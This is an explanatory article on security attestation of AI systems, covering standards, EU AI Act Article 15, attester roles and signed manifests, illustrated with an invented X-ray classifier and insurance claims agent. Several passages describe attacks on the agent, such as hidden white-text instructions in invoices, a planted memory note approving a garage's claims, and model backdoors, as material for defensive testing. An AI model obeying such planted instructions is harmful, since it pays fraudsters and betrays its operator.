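# Security attestation of AI systems and its robustness, stability and adaptability requirements

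## What attestation, robustness, stability and adaptability mean

Security attestation of an AI system means stating, based on evidence, that an identified system meets specified security requirements. A hospital that buys software to sort X-rays, or an insurer that lets a program pay claims, needs such a statement because it cannot fully examine the software itself. The practice draws on two older fields that use the word "attestation" differently. Conformity assessment, from product safety and trade, involves showing that something meets a standard. Remote attestation, from computer security, involves checking over a network which software a distant machine has loaded.

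AI systems make security attestation harder because the evidence comes from tests of one fixed version, while operators have to patch the system, retrain it and defend it against attacks unknown at the time of testing. Standards bodies use the terms robustness, stability and adaptability to describe how well a system copes with changing conditions, but their definitions do not fully agree.

### Two meanings of attestation

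*Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000:2020), the reference vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines attestation as the issue of a statement that fulfilment of a specified requirement "has been demonstrated". A specified requirement is a stated need or expectation. To assess whether an object fulfils it, an assessor first gathers information through testing, inspection or audit. That work is then reviewed for suitability and adequacy, and a decision is made on whether it has demonstrated fulfilment. Attestation is the last step, and it is always a positive statement, even though an assessment can go against the supplier. A note adds that this assurance is not in itself a contractual or legal guarantee.

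The statement is called a declaration if the supplier issues it, and a certification if the issuer is independent of the supplier and has no interest in using the product. ISO/IEC 17000 has no word for an attestation by a second party, meaning someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a purchaser or a regulator that protects consumers. An outside consultant who acts for the supplier and under its control still performs first-party work, so an "external assessment" advertised in a brochure may be only a declaration.

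Remote attestation has the narrower purpose of showing what software a remote computer has loaded. For example, a bank that rents a server wants to know that the server is running the program the bank sent and not an altered copy. The server's hardware signs a record of the software it has loaded, and the bank compares that record with the hashes it expects. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 always gives 256 bits. The same file always yields the same hash, changing one bit yields a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. Engineers in this field call the hashes "measurements", which can confuse test engineers, who would expect a measurement to be something like an error rate.

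Conformity assessment produces a judgement about whether a system meets requirements, while remote attestation proves which system is running. If the bank's program has a flaw that lets an attacker read customer records, a server running it will still return a valid record with every hash as expected, because the flaw is part of the file that the hash identifies. Conversely, a certificate for version 3.1 is of little use to a customer whose supplier has moved to version 3.2 without notice. The relying party, the person or system that acts on an attestation, needs both a sound judgement about a version and proof that this version is running. Using "attestation" for the statement about requirements and "remote attestation" for the protocol helps keep the two distinct.

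### Two example systems, and the parts they consist of

Two invented systems will make the terms concrete. Neither exists, and every figure attached to them is invented too.

The X-ray classifier flags urgent chest X-rays. It takes a frontal chest image of an adult and outputs a score between 0 and 1. The hospital's software moves any image with a score of 0.70 or more to the top of the radiologists' queue. The classifier flags 940 out of 1,000 urgent images in the vendor's test set. The vendor tested it on images from two models of X-ray machine and releases a retrained version twice a year.

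The claims agent handles about 1,200 insurance claims a day. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2022) (number 22989) defines an AI agent as an automated entity that senses and responds to its environment and takes actions to achieve its goals. This one combines a language model, which generates text, with software that turns some of the text into actions. It processes letters and photographs, looks up the customer's policy, drafts a decision, and pays amounts of up to €2,000 without a human signature. It also stores notes on earlier claims in a memory file.

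Both systems contain a model whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers (often millions or billions) that training adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. In machine-learning practice, inference means running the trained model on a new input, but ISO/IEC 22989 uses the older and wider sense from logic, reasoning from premises to conclusions. Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further, usually on a smaller set of examples, to fit it to a particular task. The model also has a configuration. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft cybersecurity standard (number 18282) from the European standards bodies, includes in that term the parameters, execution settings, integration settings and system prompts, which are standing instructions that the model receives with each input.

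A model is only one component of an AI system. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, point out that the Act mostly regulates AI systems, while machine-learning research mostly studies models. The hospital relies on the score, the cut-off of 0.70 and the queue together, so even a flawless test of the model would not detect a queue that drops every tenth image.

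### Robustness

Most of the standards define robustness in nearly the same words, as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". ISO/IEC's *Software engineering* (2022), the draft of the quality standard 25059, takes the definition from 22989 but treats robustness as a matter of degree. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025), the draft of part 3 of the 24029 series on neural networks, repeats the definition.

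If "under any circumstances" is read literally, every attestation of robustness would claim too much, because nobody can test a system under all circumstances. The 24029 series has milder wording elsewhere. The introduction to part 3 refers to "locally varying conditions", and the catalogue summary of part 1, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), refers to "varying input or operating circumstances". CEN-CENELEC expressly decline to promise protection against all possible attacks.

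The definition depends on the domain of use to be usable. This domain is the range of inputs and conditions for which the system is intended and tested. ISO/IEC 24029-3 requires an organisation to define and document the domain before any assessment, and to record whether the assessment concerns conditions inside or outside it. The draft's example is a speech recogniser for the German spoken in Germany. Background noise, a poor microphone and borrowed English technical terms are inside the domain, but Austrian German is outside it. Proportions also matter. If the developers assumed equal numbers of male and female speakers and 80% of the actual speakers are men, observed performance can differ even though no single recording is unusual. For the X-ray classifier, a grainy image from one of the two tested machines is inside the domain. An image from a third model of machine is outside it, and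 the attestation covers that image only if the scope includes it.

The word "performance" can also mislead. In software engineering, it typically means how fast a program executes, as arc42 notes in its collection of definitions. arc42 quotes the robustness definition in 25059 with "functional correctness" instead of "performance", while the 2022 draft used "performance" in the definition and "functional correctness" in the explanation. An attacker who floods the classifier with images could delay an urgent flag by an hour without making any flag wrong. Whether that breaches a robustness requirement depends on the metric, so the requirement has to specify one.

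Robustness is also measured relative to a system's original performance, which may be poor. ISO/IEC 25059 warns that machine-learning methods do not usually give correct results in all observed circumstances. A classifier that marked every image "not urgent" would lose no accuracy when noise was added to the images, so it would pass a test for loss of performance even though it is useless. A robustness requirement therefore also needs to set a minimum level of correctness.

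Definitions of robustness differ most consequentially for security in whether they cover deliberate attacks. ISO/IEC 25059 includes adversarial inputs among the conditions a robust system withstands. ISO/IEC 24029-3 treats resistance to adversarial examples, which are inputs slightly altered to cause a wrong response, as a kind of in-domain robustness. Nolte and colleagues, however, read Article 15 of the EU AI Act as limiting robustness to unintentional causes and placing intentional ones under cybersecurity, although the EU's earlier Cybersecurity Act places both under cybersecurity. Under that reading, a supplier could truthfully declare its product robust without having tested it against a single attack. For a security attestation, the wider meaning, which covers varied, unusual and hostile conditions, is safer, provided the attestation says that it uses that meaning.

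### Stability

Stability is a narrower property, which ISO/IEC 24029-3 defines as the "ability of an AI system to produce invariant output under specified perturbations on input". A tester might swap neighbouring letters in a sentence to imitate typing errors, or append a random web address to a social-media post, then check whether the output stays the same.

Unlike robustness, stability depends on how many individual outputs change. Suppose a tester adds a little noise to the 1,000 urgent X-rays, and the classifier now flags 938 of them instead of 940. Performance has fallen by 0.2 percentage points, which looks robust. But 16 images may have lost their flag while 14 gained one. In that case, 30 of the 1,000 outputs changed, a stability failure rate of 3%, and 16 patients with urgent conditions moved down the queue because of noise that no radiologist would notice.

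24029-3 separates stability from sensitivity. A sensitivity test allows the output to change within a limit. If a slight change in brightness moves a score from 0.71 to 0.69, the system passes a sensitivity test with a tolerance of 0.05. But the change also removes the flag, so the system fails a stability test on the flag. An attester has to decide whether the requirement applies to the score or the flag.

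The word "specified" in the definition matters too, because some changes of input should change the output. The claims agent should treat a claim for €200 and one for €2,000 differently, though the amounts differ by only one zero. To set a stability requirement, someone who knows insurance therefore has to judge which differences are irrelevant. For systems that act in a sequence of steps, the draft adds reachability, which is whether the system can arrive at a given set of states. For the claims agent, one such state would be a payment above €2,000 that no human has signed.

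None of these definitions covers what happens when a system receives the same input more than once. ISO notes on its page about 25059 that AI systems do not always produce the same outputs for the same inputs. The 2022 draft attributes this variation to continuous learning, but that is only part of the explanation. Language models commonly pick each word partly at random, so they can give two different answers to the same letter with no change in their weights. Consistency across repeated runs needs its own term, "run-to-run stability", and its own test.

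### Adaptability

The 2022 draft of ISO/IEC 25059 uses the term functional adaptability, which it defines as the degree to which a system can accurately acquire information from data, or from the results of its earlier actions, and use that information in future predictions. ISO/IEC include more than learning during operation, so a system that switches between ready-made classification models in response to events also counts as adaptive.

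This definition is still too narrow for attestation because it covers only what a system does by itself. Much of the adaptation that keeps an AI system secure comes from outside, when a vendor retrains the model or an engineer patches a tool. A more useful definition of adaptability is a system's ability to change its behaviour in response to new data or conditions, by itself or through updates. CEN's *Software engineering*, the European version of the standard's draft second edition, whose enquiry closed in March 2026, keeps functional adaptability and adds "service adaptability" for AI services.

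ISO/IEC 25059 states explicitly that more adaptability is not always better. A system that learns from its own earlier choices can reinforce a mistake or a human bias. If the X-ray classifier learned from radiologists' corrections, and the radiologists mostly corrected the flagged images at the top of the queue, it would seldom learn from the urgent cases it had missed.

### Why change and attestation conflict

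A hash ties an attestation to the exact bits of a system. If the vendor of the X-ray classifier changes one weight in the fifth decimal place, the file has a new hash, and a statement that quotes the old one no longer refers to it. The hash does not show how much a change matters, because correcting a spelling mistake in a comment changes it as completely as adding a hidden backdoor. A relying party wants this strictness to guard against tampering, but it also means that the attestation no longer covers the system after any repair.

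Yet a system that never changes goes out of date. Nolte and colleagues give the example of a new X-ray machine, which can alter the format or presentation of images so that they no longer resemble the training data. The model's weights are unchanged since the test and every hash still matches, but the error rate may have doubled. The test results describe past performance, while the hospital needs to know how the system will perform on future patients. ISO/IEC 17000 therefore distinguishes verification, which can confirm claims about results already obtained, from validation, which can confirm that claims about an intended future use are plausible.

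How serious the conflict is depends on what is changing. In the simplest arrangement, the weights stay frozen between updates, as with the X-ray classifier and its two releases a year. Each release is fixed, has its own hash and can be tested before use. Even here, a version can change without retraining. ISO/IEC 24029-3 notes that adapting a network to particular hardware can alter its numerical precision, which may affect robustness, and requires the organisation to account for such changes in its assessment.

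Continuous learning, which ISO/IEC 22989 defines as incremental training while the system is in operation, is harder to assess. If the classifier updated itself every night, its hash would change each time, and no laboratory could repeat a full assessment that often. 24029-3 calls for testing the updated network on both the new and the previous data, at a frequency based on the risk. Testing on the previous data is meant to detect whether a network that has improved on recent images has become worse on older ones.

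The claims agent's weights are fixed, and it changes instead through its prompts, memory and tools. If an engineer edits the system prompt to raise the payment limit from €2,000 to €5,000, the hash of the weights file stays the same. A hash that covered the prompt would reveal the edit. Memory is harder to cover because the agent writes to it with every claim. A hash that included the memory file would change about 1,200 times a day, while one that excluded it would miss a planted note telling the agent to approve everything from a certain garage. Even with the weights unchanged, such changes may amount to a substantial modification, the EU AI Act's term for an unplanned change after market entry that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.

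## Choosing the requirements and who attests to them

An attestation starts with a claim precise enough that an outsider with the right access could show it to be false. The word "secure" is too vague on its own, because no test result could contradict it. The claim names the system, the domain of use, the attacker, the property that must hold, the threshold, the date of the tests and the date the attestation expires. Published standards help specify some of these parts, but none covers them all. The value of the attestation also depends heavily on who signs it.

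### Writing a claim that someone can check

A brochure for the claims agent might contain this sentence:

> Independent experts have tested our claims agent and found it secure against prompt injection.

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone places instructions in a model's input so that the model follows them against its intended use. In draft standard prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC distinguishes direct injection, where the attacker gives the instructions to the system, from indirect injection, where the attacker hides them in a document that the system processes later. For example, a garage could hide a line of white text in an invoice. The brochure doesn't specify which of the two the experts tried, on which version, how often, or how many successful attacks they would accept.

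A better claim, again with invented figures, would read:

> Version 4.2 of the claims agent, as listed in its manifest, handles motor claims in German and English. An outsider who knows the system prompt and can submit claims and documents, but cannot access the insurer's computers, obtains a wrongful payment in fewer than 1% of attempts (95% confidence). A payment is wrongful if the policy does not cover it or covers a smaller amount. The payment software releases nothing above €2,000 without a human signature. Testing ran from 3 to 21 August 2026. This statement expires on 28 February 2027, or earlier if any item in the manifest changes.

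The manifest is the signed list of every component and setting in the attested version. The domain of use excludes letters in Polish and insurance claims for burst pipes, so the insurer knows to route those to a person. The property is defined by an outcome, a wrongful payment, so whether it holds doesn't depend on which trick the attacker used. The attested claim would still be true if the agent revealed another customer's address, so an insurer worried about such leaks needs a separate claim about them.

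The description of the attacker matters a lot, because a tester who doesn't know the system prompt will usually find fewer weaknesses than one who does. A low success rate may therefore only reflect the tester's ignorance. The number of attempts matters as much. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Someone who submits 500 manipulated claims can expect about five wrongful payments, worth at most €10,000. The insurer should decide before the tests whether it can bear that loss, because people who choose a threshold afterwards tend to set it just above the result. The number of trials needed to support the 1% figure is a statistical question.

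The sentence about €2,000 has no percentage because ordinary code outside the model enforces the limit, and a reviewer can read that code and test its boundary cases. Where a supplier can move a security property from the model into such code, the attester can make a much stronger claim with less testing.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act sets requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but it applies only to high-risk systems, which are fewer than many buyers assume. The X-ray classifier is high-risk if medical-device law requires an outside body to assess it. The claims agent probably is not, because the Act's entry on insurance covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, not paying motor claims. Its supplier can still use Article 15 as a list of properties to attest to.

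Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in these respects throughout the system's lifecycle. Nolte and colleagues point out that the Act defines neither "lifecycle" nor "consistent". Elsewhere the Act uses "lifetime", which might mean the same thing or only the years in operation. For consistency, they suggest looking at variance, the spread of a metric around its average over time. Measuring it would reveal the decline in a classifier that finds 94% of urgent images in March and 81% in June. As with robustness, the requirement also needs a minimum level, because otherwise a classifier that finds 60% every month would pass.

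Paragraph 2 requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. It places no duty on providers and gives them no numerical values to meet.

Paragraph 3 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used, in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires the instructions to also state the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested. The provider chooses the metric, and Nolte and colleagues warn that a model can look more robust under one metric than under another. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 X-rays are urgent, and that noise causes the classifier to miss 20 urgent images that it found before, with no other change. Overall accuracy falls by 0.2 percentage points, while the share of urgent images found falls by 10 points, so a vendor who wants to reassure a hospital can report the first figure.

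Paragraph 4, on robustness, requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which seems stricter than the "appropriate level" in paragraph 1. Nolte and colleagues resolve the conflict by reading paragraph 4 as the more specific rule. But they note that the Act requires providers to take account of the intended purpose and the state of the art, and allows some residual risk. With those allowances, "as possible" is fairly close to "appropriate", and the attester still has to propose and defend a number.

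The same paragraph mentions redundancy, such as back-up plans. If the classifier stops responding, the hospital could fall back on a queue in order of arrival. The paragraph also obliges providers to address feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence its later inputs, but only for systems that keep learning after release. Nolte and colleagues argue that frozen systems are not exempt, because such loops can reduce accuracy and so breach paragraph 1. They are right to press the point, because if honest garages discover which phrases get an invoice paid quickly, they will all start to use them, and the agent will face letters unlike those in its tests even though its weights have not changed.

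Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, requires systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. The measures must suit the circumstances and risks, and where appropriate they must address data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and "model flaws". Nolte and colleagues found no established counterpart in machine learning for "model flaws" and suggest that the term means flaws that let an attacker exploit AI-specific vulnerabilities.

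One proposed test for whether a vulnerability is AI-specific is to imagine replacing the model with fixed rules written by people. If the vulnerability would disappear, it is AI-specific. White text in an invoice would not affect a program that only reads the amount from a fixed field, so the claims agent's weakness to it is AI-specific. A stolen password for the payment tool would work equally well against either program, so that vulnerability is not AI-specific. The test is less helpful for a planted note in the agent's memory. That vulnerability is AI-specific, yet the best remedy may be an ordinary restriction on who can write to the memory file.

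Paragraph 4 asks for organisational measures as well as technical ones, but paragraph 5 asks only for technical solutions, and Nolte and colleagues consider it unclear whether providers must supply organisational measures anyway. Evidence that meets the literal wording of paragraph 5 may therefore leave out staff training and a rota for answering alarms. Paragraph 5 also refers only to "unauthorised third parties", which is awkward for the claims agent. A policyholder is entitled to submit a claim, even if the letter inside it is malicious, and an insurer's own employee is hardly a third party. An attestation that describes the attacker avoids having to settle whether that person is an unauthorised third party.

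Nolte and colleagues also read the article as requiring the provider to assess components separately, then combine the results into a judgement about the system. The provider can't simply add up the results, because the way components interact also matters. A model that follows one hidden instruction in fifty may be harmless if a strict payment limit applies. Two sound components may fail together if each relies on the other to check the bank account number. The attester needs component tests to find the cause of a failure and whole-system tests to support the claim about the system.

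### The European standards and their dates

The Act leaves the detail to harmonised standards, which are European standards requested by the Commission and cited in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that complies with a cited standard has a presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, public authorities then have the burden of proving that the system does not conform. The presumption covers only the legal requirements that the standard addresses, and it does not prevent an attack.

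For cybersecurity the relevant text is prEN 18282, whose prefix "pr" marks a draft. CEN-CENELEC wrote it to support Article 15(5), and they state that it can also apply to systems outside the high-risk class, so the claims agent's supplier could use it. The draft proceeds from the system's circumstances to its vulnerabilities, the threats and the risks, and then to measures, testing and documentation. It groups the measures under the five headings taken from Article 15:

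| Threat class in prEN 18282 | What it could look like in the two example systems |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Someone slips mislabelled X-rays into the images for the next retraining |
| Model poisoning | The classifier's vendor builds on a ready-made model with a hidden backdoor |
| Adversarial attacks or model evasion | A claimant alters a few pixels in a photograph so that an old dent looks new |
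| Confidentiality attacks | A rival reconstructs the classifier from thousands of its scores |
| Model flaws | The agent follows a quoted instruction as though its operator had written it |

For each class, the draft has separate subclauses on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control an attack. CEN-CENELEC use "control" for measures that limit or contain the consequences over time, which is narrower than its meaning in most security work, where it covers any safeguard. The €2,000 limit is a control in this sense because it caps the loss from a deception without preventing it.

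The draft covers threats to generative models, including language models, in a separate subclause after the five classes. Under its definitions, however, some of the claims agent's problems fall outside that subclause. The draft defines data poisoning to include tampering with data that a system retrieves or uses in operation, so a false note in the memory file may count as data poisoning even though no training takes place. An attester should describe the attack in plain words as well as by class, or two readers may think they are discussing different tests.

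The testing clause covers resistance to poisoning, adversarial testing, confidentiality, exploitation of the model or algorithm, and combined exercises by a red team, a group that plays the attacker. It has subclauses on what testers assume the attacker knows, the points in the life cycle that trigger testing, and acceptance criteria. These three subclauses correspond closely to the attacker, date and threshold in a checkable claim. A supplier that cites the standard still needs to state these details, because the person who relies on the attestation needs to know which attacker and pass mark the supplier used.

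CEN-CENELEC do not promise protection against every attack, and they leave providers some choice of defence. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider may use an alternative and justify it in the technical documentation. Two suppliers could therefore conform with quite different defences, so a buyer should ask for the justifications. The draft also leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards, so defences against the use of a stolen password, as in the earlier example, need separate evidence.

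The German public enquiry on CEN-CENELEC's draft ended on 15 July 2026. That month, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, still listed the draft as under development. The standard creates no presumption of conformity until the Official Journal cites a final version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure in which a draft that receives a positive vote at enquiry can skip the formal vote, and the committee then deals with comments in the next edition. The final version may therefore be published with known faults, so an attestation should quote the standard's edition as well as its number.

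Robustness is in a worse position because many guides cite a standard whose subject has changed. They refer readers to prEN 18229-2, "Accuracy and robustness", as does the robustness guideline from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* and Portail Qualité both now give the title of part 2 as "Transparency". DIN, the German standards body, still shows the old title in its *AI trustworthiness framework*, but the abstract below it is about transparency, so a supplier that follows the old reference will find the wrong document. Accuracy and robustness now have their own projects, which DIN lists as parts 4 and 5 and which both began on 4 August 2026.

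This leaves little time before the law applies. In 2024 the JRC, the Commission's research service, expected the high-risk provisions to start two or three years after the Act. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, as *The National Law Review* reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Systems on the Act's own list of high-risk uses must comply from 2 December 2027, and AI in separately regulated products, such as the X-ray classifier, from 2 August 2028. Part 2 of the framework began in September 2025 and has a draft dated January 2027, sixteen months later. If part 5 takes as long, the first draft on robustness will appear in December 2027, when the first duties begin, so providers should plan to justify their own robustness thresholds.

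### Certifying a process and certifying behaviour

The only harmonised standard so far, EN 18286, covers quality management systems. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its legal effect to 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. The announcement mentions cybersecurity among the subjects, which could mislead a hurried buyer, because the standard gives no presumption of conformity with Article 15 of the Act. The presumption applies to Article 17, on quality management, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026).

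A quality management system is a company's set of procedures for assigning responsibility, keeping records, testing releases and handling complaints. An auditor can confirm that the supplier of the claims agent tests every release against prompt injection, that a named manager reviews the results and that staff follow the procedure. The supplier could do all this and still release a version in which prompt injection succeeds 12% of the time, if the manager accepts the risk. A small firm with no written procedure might produce one version that passes every test.

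A process certificate has an advantage for systems that change because it is not tied to one version. It can remain valid when version 4.3 replaces version 4.2, and it gives some reason to expect that someone will test the new version properly. Evidence about behaviour applies to only one version, but it indicates how often the agent will pay a fraudster, which is what an insurer needs to know. A buyer who can get only one of the two should choose behavioural evidence for a system it is about to switch on, and a process certificate before signing a long contract for updates.

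ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, is also about process, and ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies against it. Portail Qualité also lists ISO/IEC 42007, on how to design conformity assessment schemes for AI systems themselves. That document and prEN 18285, a European draft on the same general subject, were both still under development in July 2026, so certification of processes is clearly ahead of certification of systems.

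Security standards often fall somewhere between the two. EN 304 223, from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, sets baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems. It grew out of a British government code of practice, and ETSI announced it as a full European Standard in January 2026. Its thirteen principles cover a system's design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. To follow them, developers and operators must model threats, keep track of assets, protect their infrastructure, test and monitor. Suppliers can already use the standard, unlike prEN 18282. But the Commission addressed its AI Act request to CEN and CENELEC, so meeting ETSI's standard does not create a presumption of conformity with Article 15. The standard also does not set a maximum success rate for attacks on a motor-claims agent, and a general standard could not sensibly set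 one.

HITRUST, a US organisation whose certificates are common in healthcare, offers an AI security certification as an add-on to its general security assessments. It covers up to 44 AI-specific controls (safeguards), depending on the system. An outside assessor checks whether the safeguards exist and work, and HITRUST reviews the file before issuing the certificate. The organisation that wants the certificate pays. This gives a hospital better evidence than a policy document, because someone has examined the deployed safeguards. To learn how many urgent X-rays the classifier misses under attack, the hospital would have to ask for those results separately.

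### Who should attest

The best-informed attester is usually the one with the most to gain from a favourable result.

| Attester | What it can examine | Who normally pays |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Everything, including weights, source code and failed tests | The supplier |
| Customer | The system's outputs on the customer's own cases, and documents that the contract secures | The customer |
| Accredited certification body | Procedures, records, staff interviews and samples of work; the system itself if the scheme includes tests | The supplier |
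| Frontier-model auditor | Whatever the developer agrees to open, from a public interface to internal models and records | The developer, a donor or a government |
| Assessor appointed by an authority | Whatever the law entitles the authority to demand | The authority |

Accreditation means that another body has checked the certifier's competence and impartiality. It reduces the conflict of interest that arises when the supplier pays the certifier, but does not remove it, because the supplier can still choose among accredited firms. The AI Act allows providers to assess their own systems for most uses on its high-risk list, so the supplier's declaration will remain the most common form of attestation.

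The United States tried to make such declarations stronger by having a named person sign them. Under White House memoranda of 2022 and 2023, federal agencies had to obtain a secure-software attestation form from their suppliers. The chief executive, or a delegate with authority to bind the company, confirmed that the company developed its software in secure environments, made an effort to maintain trusted sources of code, kept records of where components came from and checked for vulnerabilities. A deliberately false statement could be a crime. Suppliers could instead submit an assessment by an approved outside assessor.

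Agencies received a signed form but no evidence unless they asked for it. The form covered development practices but not how a model behaves under attack. In January 2026 the Office of Management and Budget, which issues rules to federal agencies, withdrew the two memoranda through memorandum M-26-05. It objected that the regime had put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Agencies may still use the form but now decide for themselves what assurance they need. The criticism is reasonable, because an agency can learn little from thousands of identical signed forms about which supplier is careless. But the risk of prosecution gives the executive who signs the form a reason to question the engineers closely, and an agency that drops the form without demanding test results has less assurance than before.

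A customer that runs its own tests avoids the supplier's conflict of interest. The insurer can give the claims agent 5,000 old claims with known outcomes, plant instructions in some of them and count the wrongful payments. But it can't inspect the model's weights or see the tests that the supplier ran and discarded. Small customers often can't afford such tests, and ten insurers that each test the same product waste a good deal of money. An industry association could commission one set of tests for all of them, with a bigger budget and the same interests as the customers.

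The problem of access is most severe for auditors of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. To address it, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), from the non-profit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), proposes four "AI Assurance Levels". The lowest covers time-limited audits of particular systems, in which the auditor accepts much of what the company provides. Higher levels require deeper access and attention to the whole organisation, and the highest requires continuous verification that would remain reliable even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. AVERI recommends the lowest level as a baseline for frontier AI and the next one up as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

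The levels are useful because they describe how much confidence an audit can justify, which the word "audited" alone does not. An auditor with two weeks and a public interface may do excellent work and still be unable to tell whether the company tested a different version for its own report. A high level also has drawbacks, because deep access to weights and security records makes the auditor a target for theft, and few people are both skilled enough to do the work and independent of the companies concerned.

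In the US, Illinois SB 315 concerns independent audits of frontier developers, while California AB 1405, as drafted in 2025, concerns the auditors. It would require those who carry out AI audits required by state law to enrol with a state agency, and would let members of the public report misconduct. Enrolment would help a relying party find out who an auditor is and whether anyone has complained, but it would not show that the auditor's tests were any good.

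The EU is trying a different arrangement for general-purpose models with systemic risk, a legal class tied to very large amounts of training computation. ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* reports that the Commission's AI Office has chosen a consortium of two consultancies, Capgemini and Wavestone, and France's national testing laboratory to develop evaluation tools and carry out technical assessments on demand. The developer does not pick its assessor, which removes one common reason for leniency. But consultancies have many clients, so anyone relying on their findings still has reason to check whether the developer is one of them.

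For the claims agent, it would be sensible for the supplier to sign the full claim and hand over its raw results, including failures. The insurer, or an outside tester it chooses and pays, would then repeat part of the attack testing with documents the supplier has not seen. If the two success rates differ by more than chance can explain, the insurer should withhold the agent's authority to pay until someone finds out why.

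## Recording exactly which system is attested

The attestation claim for version 4.2 of the claims agent refers to a manifest because a version number alone is weak evidence of which system was attested. The supplier can reword a prompt or swap a tool without changing the number. The supplier and the attester have to agree on what belongs to the attested system before anyone writes the manifest.

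### Drawing the boundary

A workable rule is to include every part of the system that, if changed, could alter the result of a test supporting the claim. This covers the weights, the agent's prompt and the agent's connection to the payment tool. CEN-CENELEC's definition of configuration includes the prompt and the connection, but it leaves out the code that enforces the €2,000 limit because it covers only what influences the model's behaviour. That code must also be included, because the limit is part of the claim.

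*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes a model's identity, which a hash of its weights can establish, from an agent's identity, which also depends on its system prompt and the tools it may use. Two insurers could run agents with identical weights, with only the first insurer's agent instructed to refuse invoices that lack a tax number. The second insurer would learn little about its own risk from tests of the first insurer's agent.

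| Part | A change that could alter the claims agent's behaviour | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The vendor fine-tunes the model on new letters | Hash of each weights file |
| Numerical precision | An engineer stores the weights in 4 bits instead of 16 to save memory | Hash of the converted file, plus the conversion settings |
| Tokenizer and chat template | An update splits "€2.000" into different pieces | Hash of both files |
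| Inference code | A new library version cuts off long letters earlier | Hash of the installed program |
| Sampling settings | A higher temperature makes unlikely words more frequent | The values, in a hashed text file |
| System prompt | Someone deletes the sentence about suspicious invoices | Hash of the full text |
| Filters | The filter for hidden text skips PDF attachments | Hash of the code and its rules |
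| Retrieval data | The policy database gains a free-text field | Hash of a snapshot, or rules on who may write what |
| Memory | A planted note recommends a certain garage | Hash of the starting file, plus rules for writing |
| Tool descriptions | The payment tool's description no longer gives the currency | Hash of the text |
| Outside services | A repair-cost service raises its estimates | Name, address, version and date of the last check |

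The tokenizer splits text into the pieces a language model processes, and the chat template arranges instructions, letters and replies into one input. Temperature controls how often the model picks a less likely word.

A wider boundary means that more changes end the attestation. If the manifest includes the server's operating system, for example, every monthly patch does so unless the supplier retests. The supplier can reasonably leave the operating system out here, because the claim already assumes an attacker who cannot access the insurer's computers. The manifest would need to include it if the claim covered attackers with that access.

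### Building the manifest

The supplier first copies everything inside the boundary into one folder and stops all edits to it. Some settings have no file of their own, so someone has to export them to a text file that can be hashed. The temperature, for example, may exist only in a web console.

The next item to record is a hash of each file. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry coalition on AI security, recommends separate hashes for all but small models. Separate hashes let several processors work at once and let users check only the files they need. Hashing still takes noticeable time for the largest models, which exceed a terabyte according to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025). At 500 megabytes a second, hashing a terabyte takes 33 minutes, and every fine-tuning or conversion requires hashing the model again.

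The supplier then lists the files with their hashes. An extract might look like this, with the hashes shortened:

```
claims-agent 4.2, manifest of 31 July 2026
weights/part-1.safetensors     7c1e...40ab
weights/part-2.safetensors     e93d...5f12
tokenizer.json                 08b7...c6d9
prompts/system.txt             b45a...1e07
settings/sampling.json         2fd0...9a38
tools/pay-claim.json           d618...77ce
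filters/hidden-text.py         51af...0b93
payment/limit-service.tar      a20c...e4f5
```

The date matters because testing began on 3 August, and the testers could use the list to check that they had exactly these files. The list also needs a fixed order and layout, because a stray space would change its hash. The attestation can include that hash, a short string that identifies the whole version.

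The supplier signs the list with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature. A thief who copies a long-lived key can sign malicious files until somebody notices. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, reduces this risk by using certificates that expire soon after they are issued. It also records signatures in a public log, where a supplier can look for any it did not make. A supplier that wants to keep its release dates private can run its own Sigstore instance.

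Publishing means putting the signed list where customers can get it, normally in a separate file beside the model so that the model's own files stay unchanged. The prompt can remain secret because the list contains only its hash. Hashing doesn't hide the contents of a very short file, such as one containing only the temperature setting, because a competitor could hash every plausible value until one matched.

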